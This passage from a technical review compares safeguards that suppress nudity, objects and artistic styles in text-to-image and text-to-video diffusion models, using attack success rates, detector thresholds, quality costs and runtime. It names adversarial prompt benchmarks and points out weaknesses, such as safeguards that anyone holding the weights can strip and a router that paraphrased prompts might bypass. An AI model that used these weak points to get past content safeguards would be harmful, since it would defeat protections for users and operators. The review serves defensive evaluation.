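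*Decoupled Safety Control* also proposes an addition to both methods, which it calls DSC. SLD and SAFREE use the same description of unsafe content to decide what to avoid, how to correct the picture and when to stop. DSC makes these decisions separately at each step, based on the half-finished picture. It can add a correction in full, or first remove the part that overlaps with the rest of the prompt. It can also add nothing and leave the ordinary safeguard to work alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rates in percent were:

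| Prompts | No safeguard | SLD | SLD with DSC | SAFREE | SAFREE with DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79.7 | 48.1 | 8.9 | 27.8 | 2.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.9 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 35.3 | 13.7 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.2 | 88.1 | 16.9 | 60.1 | 16.7 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, adding DSC to SAFREE cut its Ring-A-Bell rate from 0.278 (22 of 79 prompts) to 0.038 (3 of 79). FID improved from 23.0 to 17.5, while the CLIP score fell from 31.24 to 30.82. On an H100, DSC added 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.94 seconds per image.

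Human raters who didn't know which method produced each image judged 13.1% of the SAFREE with DSC images from MMA-Diffusion prompts to be unsafe, so missed detections by NudeNet don't fully explain the low rate. But the prompts came from fixed lists, and nobody searched for new ones that could get past the finished safeguard.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts and detector settings. For plain SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Ring-A-Bell success rate is 22.4% in Cai and colleagues' study, 27.8% in *Decoupled Safety Control*, 64% in Na and colleagues' study and 74.7% in Nguyen and Patel's. A developer can therefore compare methods only within a single study.

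### Harmless requests altered by mistake

A safeguard can degrade the results of a small share of harmless requests even when average quality stays high. CGCE's nudity classifier wrongly flagged 2,154 of 30,000 ordinary COCO captions (7.2%) when using CLIP embeddings, and the T5 version wrongly flagged 11%.

If 10 out of 1,000 requests to a service ask for nudity, the CLIP version would flag nearly all 10, along with about 71 of the 990 harmless ones. About seven out of eight flagged requests would then be harmless, so the flags would be a poor basis for refusing requests or closing accounts. A mistake is less serious in CGCE because it only adjusts the prompt.

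Nguyen and Patel's formula rescales every step of the adjustment to a fixed fraction of the embedding's length, however small the gradient. It therefore does not support their argument that the adjustment barely affects wrongly flagged prompts because harmless words have small gradients. On the 2,154 captions, the adjustment lowered the CLIP score from 31.81 to 30.68, while SAFREE lowered it only to 31.40. The pictures still looked natural, as FID improved slightly, but they followed their captions less closely.

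These mistakes explain only part of CGCE's effect on ordinary prompts. A drop of 1.13 on 7.2% of captions would lower the overall average by 0.08, but the reported average fell by 0.28. If the other captions passed through unchanged, something else must have differed between the two measurements.

SAFREE is least selective when blocking artists' styles. Nguyen and Patel used it to block Van Gogh's style and measured how much the images differed from the original model's, on a perceptual scale where 0 means no change. The difference was 0.42 for Van Gogh prompts and 0.38 for prompts for other artists, so SAFREE altered images in other artists' styles almost as much as those in Van Gogh's. CGCE's figures were 0.43 and 0.00. In a similar test by Na and colleagues, the figures were 0.39 and 0.25 for SAFREE, 0.28 and 0.12 for SLD, and 0.46 and 0.08 for STG.

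### Easy to change and easy to remove

An operator can set a new SLD or SAFREE policy by changing a few words, and can apply different rules in different countries or to different users. CGCE takes a little longer because each concept needs its own classifier, but training one takes 440 seconds, compared with about 4,500 for ESD. The classifier works with any generator that uses the same text encoder.

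Each new policy still needs testing because adding a category can weaken protection against another, as happened with hate and sexual content. Even replacing words with synonyms changed SLD's failure rate by ten points.

Someone who holds the weights can delete any of these safeguards and recover the original generator, so attaching SLD or SAFREE to a published model does little to prevent deliberate misuse. The safeguards can still help people who leave them on, since Stable Diffusion sometimes generates inappropriate content that users didn't request.

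A company that hosts the model itself can keep users from removing the safeguard and can also add one to a model whose weights it has already edited. Na and colleagues added several sampling-time methods to DUO, a fine-tuning method that trains a generator to prefer safe images over unsafe ones, and tested the combinations on violent content. Someone who stole such a model could remove the sampling-time safeguard at once but would still have to undo the fine-tuning.

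## Concept removal in text-to-video models: the CogVideoX comparison

A text-to-video model denoises all the frames of a clip together, in one latent that covers both time and space. Most erasure methods for video adapt ideas from image generators, but video introduces additional problems. The concept may reappear in a few frames. Uneven corrections can make objects flicker or change shape as they move. The unwanted concept can also be a movement, such as fighting, which no single frame fully shows.

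Video also makes every test slower. CogVideoX, the open model in the main comparison below, takes about three minutes to generate one clip on an H100 data-centre GPU. At that speed, the 149 samples needed to detect a 2% failure rate would take about seven and a half hours for a single prompt.

### Two weight edits and two sampling-time methods

*T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies ESD's objective to video, with velocities in place of noise predictions. It trains only small adapters placed after the attention layers. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained to forget a concept using only its name still generates the concept when the prompt adds context. This matters more for video because current video models are usually designed for long prompts that a language model has expanded from a user's short request. They therefore had a language model write detailed training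 prompts. On HunyuanVideo, another open model, leaving out the detailed prompts raised the share of frames with nudity from 12.7% to 50.7%.

Two further loss terms limit the damage. One confines the adapters to patches of the video that attend strongly to the concept's words. The other holds the model's predictions steady for a related concept, which is "person" when the target is nudity. Without this second term, HunyuanVideo's score for generating ordinary objects fell from 87.0 to 68.4. Ye and colleagues set the second term's weight to zero for CogVideoX.

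Refusal Vector also edits the weights, but without a training loop. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing a model's activity on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, extracting the main direction in which the activity differs, and building that direction into the weights. Its developers designed it for Open-Sora 2.0, whose layers process text and video with separate weights.

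*VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It filters the prompt's embeddings much as SAFREE does, and it steers each frame's noise prediction away from the concept with a correction like SLD's. The strength of the correction depends on the difference between the predictions for the filtered prompt and for the concept, averaged over all frames so that it does not jump from one frame to the next. The correction starts near zero and grows during sampling, which lets the early steps settle the composition. In the formula as printed, the strength also falls to zero when the two predictions match, leaving ordinary guidance towards the concept, but because of a large multiplier this would require a very close match.

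SIRUS comes from Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*. The operator supplies several names for the concept. The program places them in short template sentences, encodes the sentences, and finds the directions that the resulting embeddings share. It removes those directions from matching tokens in the user's prompt, then makes three predictions per step: $\epsilon_u$ without a prompt, $\epsilon_t$ with the edited prompt, and $\epsilon_c$ with a reference prompt that describes the concept. The difference between the last two estimates what would bring the concept back, and the sampler subtracts it:

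$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{final}}=\epsilon_u+s\,(\epsilon_t-\epsilon_u)-\eta\,w_i\,m_t,\qquad d_t=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_t$$

where $m_t$ is a capped and smoothed version of $d_t$, and $w_i$ sets how strongly it applies at step $i$. Suppose that for one number in the latent the three predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With a guidance scale of 6, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.0. The concept direction is 0.4, but if the cap equals the prompt's own effect, it shrinks to 0.3. Subtracting five times that amount leaves 0.5.

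SIRUS applies this correction at full strength from the start, then fades it out, the reverse of VideoEraser's schedule. The correction contributes more to removal than the projection does. Success at removing nudity fell from 80% to 42% without the reference prompt, and to 62% without the projection.

### Four frames out of sixteen

In July 2026, Chen and Feng compared SIRUS with the other methods on nudity, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. They sampled 16 frames from each clip and ran a classifier on each one. A clip failed if the classifier detected the concept in at least four frames. All the reported rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 clips per concept.

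Under this rule, a clip with nudity in three of the sixteen frames counts as a successful removal. Chen and Feng's appendix also reports the share of clips with the concept in any sampled frame. The table gives both failure rates in percent.

| Concept | SIRUS: 4+ frames | SIRUS: any frame | VideoEraser: 4+ frames | VideoEraser: any frame | Refusal Vector: 4+ frames | Refusal Vector: any frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
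| Nudity | 20 | 30 | 48 | 54 | 72 | 78 |
| Church | 52 | 74 | 66 | 76 | 96 | 96 |
| Garbage truck | 20 | 28 | 70 | 78 | 90 | 98 |
| Parachute | 50 | 64 | 72 | 78 | 96 | 96 |
| Van Gogh's style | 6 | 10 | 22 | 28 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 29.6 | 41.2 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 75.6 |

The stricter rule raises SIRUS's average failure rate by more than a third. SIRUS still leads, but for churches its advantage over VideoEraser shrinks from 14 percentage points to 2, or one clip in 50.

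The right threshold depends on the purpose. A single frame of nudity can make a clip unusable, but a glimpse of a church seldom matters. The any-frame rule is also more sensitive to detector errors. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of frames, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one frame in 28% of harmless 16-frame clips, but four or more in almost none. Real errors are probably correlated, since neighbouring frames look alike.

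After SIRUS, nudity appeared in 30% of clips and 15.9% of all frames, so affected clips showed it in about half their frames on average. For parachutes, the average was about two thirds. Brief appearances were a significant minority of the failures. For nudity, 10% of all clips, or a third of those affected, showed it in only one to three frames.

Chen and Feng do not report how often the unedited CogVideoX generates each concept, which makes the success rates harder to interpret. When Ye and colleagues tested a small version of CogVideoX before any erasure, their classifier failed to recognise the requested object in 21.6% of frames, and in 78.5% when the object was a cassette player. Some of the clips counted as successes for SIRUS may therefore have lacked the concept even without erasure.

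Refusal Vector's results can't be fairly compared with the others either, because Chen and Feng ran it on Open-Sora 2.0 and everything else on CogVideoX. They also designed SIRUS, the scoring rule and the comparison themselves. The classifier comes from the earlier image study by Liu and colleagues, which Feng co-authored.

### When the person disappears

Chen and Feng retested nudity removal with disguised requests adapted from T2VSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark for unsafe video generation. The disguises included paraphrases, indirect descriptions, role-play and obfuscated wording. Nobody optimised the prompts against these safeguards, so this is a black-box test of what a persistent user might try.

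They also measured how often people remained in the video. A person detector found the frames of the unedited clip that contained a person, then checked whether the corresponding frames still did after erasure. All figures are percentages, and failure again means at least four of 16 frames.

| Method | Ordinary prompts: failure | Ordinary prompts: people retained | Disguised prompts: failure | Disguised prompts: frames with nudity | Disguised prompts: people retained |
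|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | 48 | 73.7 | 78 | 74.4 | 79.7 |
| Refusal Vector | 72 | 81.2 | 66 | 59.0 | 81.4 |
| SIRUS | 20 | 78.5 | 24 | 21.9 | 72.9 |
| SAFREE | 48 | 75.2 | 14 | 9.8 | 25.7 |
| T2VUnlearning | 12 | 33.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

T2VUnlearning has by far the lowest failure rate, with one failure in what were probably 50 clips. But the detector no longer found a person in about nine out of ten frames that should have shown one. A clip of an empty room passes because it contains no nudity, even if the user asked for a dancer and a good safeguard would have produced a clothed one.

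SAFREE unexpectedly let nudity through less often with disguised prompts than with ordinary ones, because it also removed more of the people. It kept three quarters of them with ordinary prompts but only a quarter with disguised ones. The disguised prompts may have led it to strip out much more of the request.

A better measure would be the share of frames that show a person without nudity. Chen and Feng do not report it, but subtracting the share of frames with nudity from the share of people retained gives a rough minimum, assuming every unedited frame showed a person. For disguised prompts, this minimum is 51% for SIRUS, 22% for Refusal Vector, 16% for SAFREE, 9% for T2VUnlearning and 5% for VideoEraser. SIRUS's lead is much clearer by this estimate than by its failure rate.

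T2VUnlearning's low retention is probably due largely to its settings. Ye and colleagues measured retention after nudity removal on HunyuanVideo, where their loss included a term protecting "person". On CogVideoX they switched that term off and more than doubled the erasure strength. When they tried the higher strength on HunyuanVideo, nudity fell to 1.2% of frames, but the score for ordinary objects dropped from 87.0 to 73.5. Restoring the protective term on CogVideoX might keep more people but remove less nudity.

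A service that must never show nudity may accept a video with the person missing, but refusing the request would take less computation than spending three minutes generating an empty scene.

### Better results for VideoEraser elsewhere

VideoEraser's 78% failure rate differs sharply from its developers' results. Xu and colleagues tested it on AnimateDiff, which adds motion layers to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using adversarial prompts from research on image generators. Li and colleagues later ran four of the same attacks on Wan2.1, a newer video transformer, while evaluating their method, FADE. The figures are attack success rates for nudity, in percent.

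| Attack | AnimateDiff: no safeguard | AnimateDiff: VideoEraser | Wan2.1: no safeguard | Wan2.1: VideoEraser | Wan2.1: FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 95.8 | 28.4 | 93.3 | 31.5 | 21.6 |
| P4D | 78.8 | 39.1 | 76.4 | 41.9 | 32.1 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 55.6 | 10.6 | 52.2 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 65.5 | 21.2 | 61.3 | 23.5 | 14.6 |

Li and colleagues had no reason to favor a rival, so their figures support the original ones. Still, the close agreement is surprising because the two generators have such different designs.

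Differences in the prompts may explain much of the gap with Chen and Feng's result. These attacks come from research on image models, and most search for strings of tokens, while the disguised requests use natural language. VideoEraser decides which tokens to change by masking each one and measuring the effect on an average over the whole prompt. In a long role-play prompt, no single token may shift that average much. Ye and colleagues also say that detailed prompts weaken methods that manipulate the prompt.

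Prompts are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the studies also disagree about plain objects on CogVideoX. Chen and Feng still found churches, garbage trucks and parachutes in 58% to 61% of frames after VideoEraser. Li and colleagues tested five object classes on the smaller CogVideoX-2B, and their classifier's confidence that the erased object was present averaged only 18.3%. VideoEraser's robustness on CogVideoX will remain uncertain until someone runs both sets of prompts with the same code and settings.

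### Time, memory and training

Chen and Feng timed one clip per method on a single H100. The last column gives the work needed before the first clip.

| Method on CogVideoX | Seconds per clip | Peak memory (GiB) | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 181 | 27.1 | – |
| SAFREE | 182 | 27.9 | None |
| T2VUnlearning | 194 | 43.2 | About 4 hours on one V100 |
| SIRUS | 224 | 29.7 | None |
| VideoEraser | 263 | 28.9 | None |

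Each method was timed on only one clip, so a difference of a second or two isn't meaningful, but the larger gaps fit what the methods do. As with image models, a third prediction at every step can add up to 50% to the running time, which is close to VideoEraser's 45% and to the factor of 1.4 that Xu and colleagues report. SIRUS stops making its third prediction partway through sampling, and its overhead of 24% suggests that it makes this prediction for about half the steps. SAFREE added 47% to Stable Diffusion's running time in two image studies and almost nothing here, so its CogVideoX version presumably omits the third prediction.

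T2VUnlearning's 16 extra gigabytes are hard to attribute to a few small adapters and may come from how its code loads or runs the model. It takes 30 seconds less per clip than SIRUS, so it makes up for its four hours of training after 480 clips. The older V100 is also cheaper than the H100.

Refusal Vector took about three hours to prepare on two H100s. Afterwards, Open-Sora 2.0 took 118 seconds to generate a clip with or without it. On Wan2.2, SIRUS raised the time per clip from 743 to 961 seconds, an increase of about 29%, or just over three and a half minutes.

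### FADE and the worst frame

An average over frames can hide a brief reappearance. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the *reactivation gap*. If $s_f$ is a classifier's confidence that frame $f$ shows the concept, and the clip has $F$ frames, the gap is

$$\max_f s_f-\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f$$

If a 16-frame clip has a confidence of 0.9 in one frame and zero in the rest, the average is only 0.06, but the gap between the maximum and the average is 0.84. A clip that shows the concept throughout has a gap near zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the average.

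FADE begins with an edit like UCE's, which works on Wan2.1 because that model still has cross-attention layers. The edit takes about a minute and leaves the concepts largely visible. FADE then trains a small adapter for each concept, whose strength can vary with the frame and the denoising step. One part of the loss looks only at the $k$ frames with the largest errors $\delta_f$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{max\text{-}leak}}=\frac1k\sum_{f\in\mathrm{top}\,k}\delta_f$$

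At generation time, a router compares the prompt's tokens with each concept's name and switches on the adapters that match.

Li and colleagues erased 16 concepts from CogVideoX. For nine objects, FADE reduced the classifier's average confidence from 77.8% to 4.9%, compared with 15.5% for VideoEraser, 60.1% for Refusal Vector and 65.7% for T2VUnlearning. Methods developed for image models transferred poorly, leaving confidence at 54.0% with MACE and 71.6% with UCE. On the I2P prompts, the share of frames with nudity fell from 84% to 19% with FADE and to 42% with VideoEraser.

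Making the adapters treat every frame alike slightly lowered the average confidence for objects, from 4.9% to 4.2%, but widened the gap between the worst frame and the average from 2.7 to 8.5 points. Confidence in the worst frame therefore rose from 7.6% to 12.7% on average. Judged only by the average across frames, this failure would have looked like an improvement. The comparison with other methods uses averages, so it does not show how often a concept briefly appears in their clips.

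Another variant trained one adapter on all 16 concepts. Its average of 1.8% was the lowest of all, but, as with the vanishing people, the model lost much else, and its videos were severely degraded. Its Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID, was 729, compared with 159 for FADE and 147 for the unedited model.

Each adapter takes about four hours to train on an L20 GPU, and two active adapters slow each step by 4.5%. The router is the obvious place to attack, because no adapter switches on if a description does not resemble the concept's name closely enough. Only the weak initial edit then remains. Li and colleagues have not tested attacks on the router.

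### FOMO and the rest of the scene

Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, try to change the concept and leave the rest of the clip as it was. The developer pairs each unwanted prompt with a safe one, such as the same scene with a clothed person. In every frame, the program finds the patch that responds most strongly to the concept's words, then marks other patches with similar internal activity. This gives a mask $M$. If $H(c)$ and $H(c')$ are the original model's attention outputs for the unwanted and safe prompts, training moves the edited model towards

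$$H^*=H(c)+\alpha\,M\odot\big[H(c')-H(c)\big]$$

A second loss keeps the attention values outside the mask close to the original model's.

Rudnik and colleagues tested nudity removal on HunyuanVideo with four sets of prompts, including one from T2VSafetyBench. They also used that benchmark's scoring method, in which a vision-language model classifies each video as safe or unsafe. Scene similarity measures how closely each clip matches the unedited model's, with 1 meaning identical. The last column is a benchmark score for how much movement the clips contain.

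| Method | Unsafe clips (%) | Scene similarity | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (HunyuanVideo) | 53.1 | – | 48.5 |
| Negative prompt | 55.8 | 0.59 | 61.0 |
| SAFREE | 26.1 | 0.50 | 43.8 |
| T2VUnlearning | 23.0 | 0.39 | 46.6 |
| FOMO | 19.5 | 0.65 | 58.1 |
| ESD | 1.8 | 0.20 | 36.6 |

ESD removed almost all the nudity, along with most of the original scene and a quarter of the movement. Its motion smoothness score hardly changed (99.4, against 99.5 for the unedited model), since a nearly still clip is also smooth. SIRUS scored 0.818 on Chen and Feng's quality measure, against 0.834 for the unedited CogVideoX. That measure includes smoothness but not the amount of movement, so it cannot show whether SIRUS made clips more static.

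Scene similarity is also biased, because a method that changes nothing scores well. In FOMO's ablation on one set of detailed prompts, the replacement loss alone left 4% of clips unsafe, with a similarity of 0.54. Adding the preservation loss raised similarity to 0.68 but also raised the unsafe share to 26%. For nudity, many developers would prefer the replacement loss alone, which matched ESD's 4% unsafe share and had a much higher similarity than ESD's 0.24.

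FOMO can also erase movements, for which it uses only the attention heads whose activity varies most from frame to frame. Across six actions, including running, dancing and fighting, the average share of clips showing the unwanted movement fell from 96.7% to 12.5%. Running remained in 20% of clips.

### Fine-tuning an erased video model

None of these five papers reports what happens when someone fine-tunes an erased video model on harmless clips. Concept resurgence in image models makes this an important test for T2VUnlearning, which uses the same objective as ESD. T2VUnlearning, FADE and FOMO also keep all or most of their erasure in small adapters. Later training could disturb these adapters, and anyone with the weights can remove them.

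SIRUS, VideoEraser and SAFREE leave the generator's weights unchanged, so there is no erasure in the weights for fine-tuning to undo. Fine-tuning could still weaken their protection if the fine-tuned model learned to associate the concept with words or visual patterns that the safeguard does not cover.
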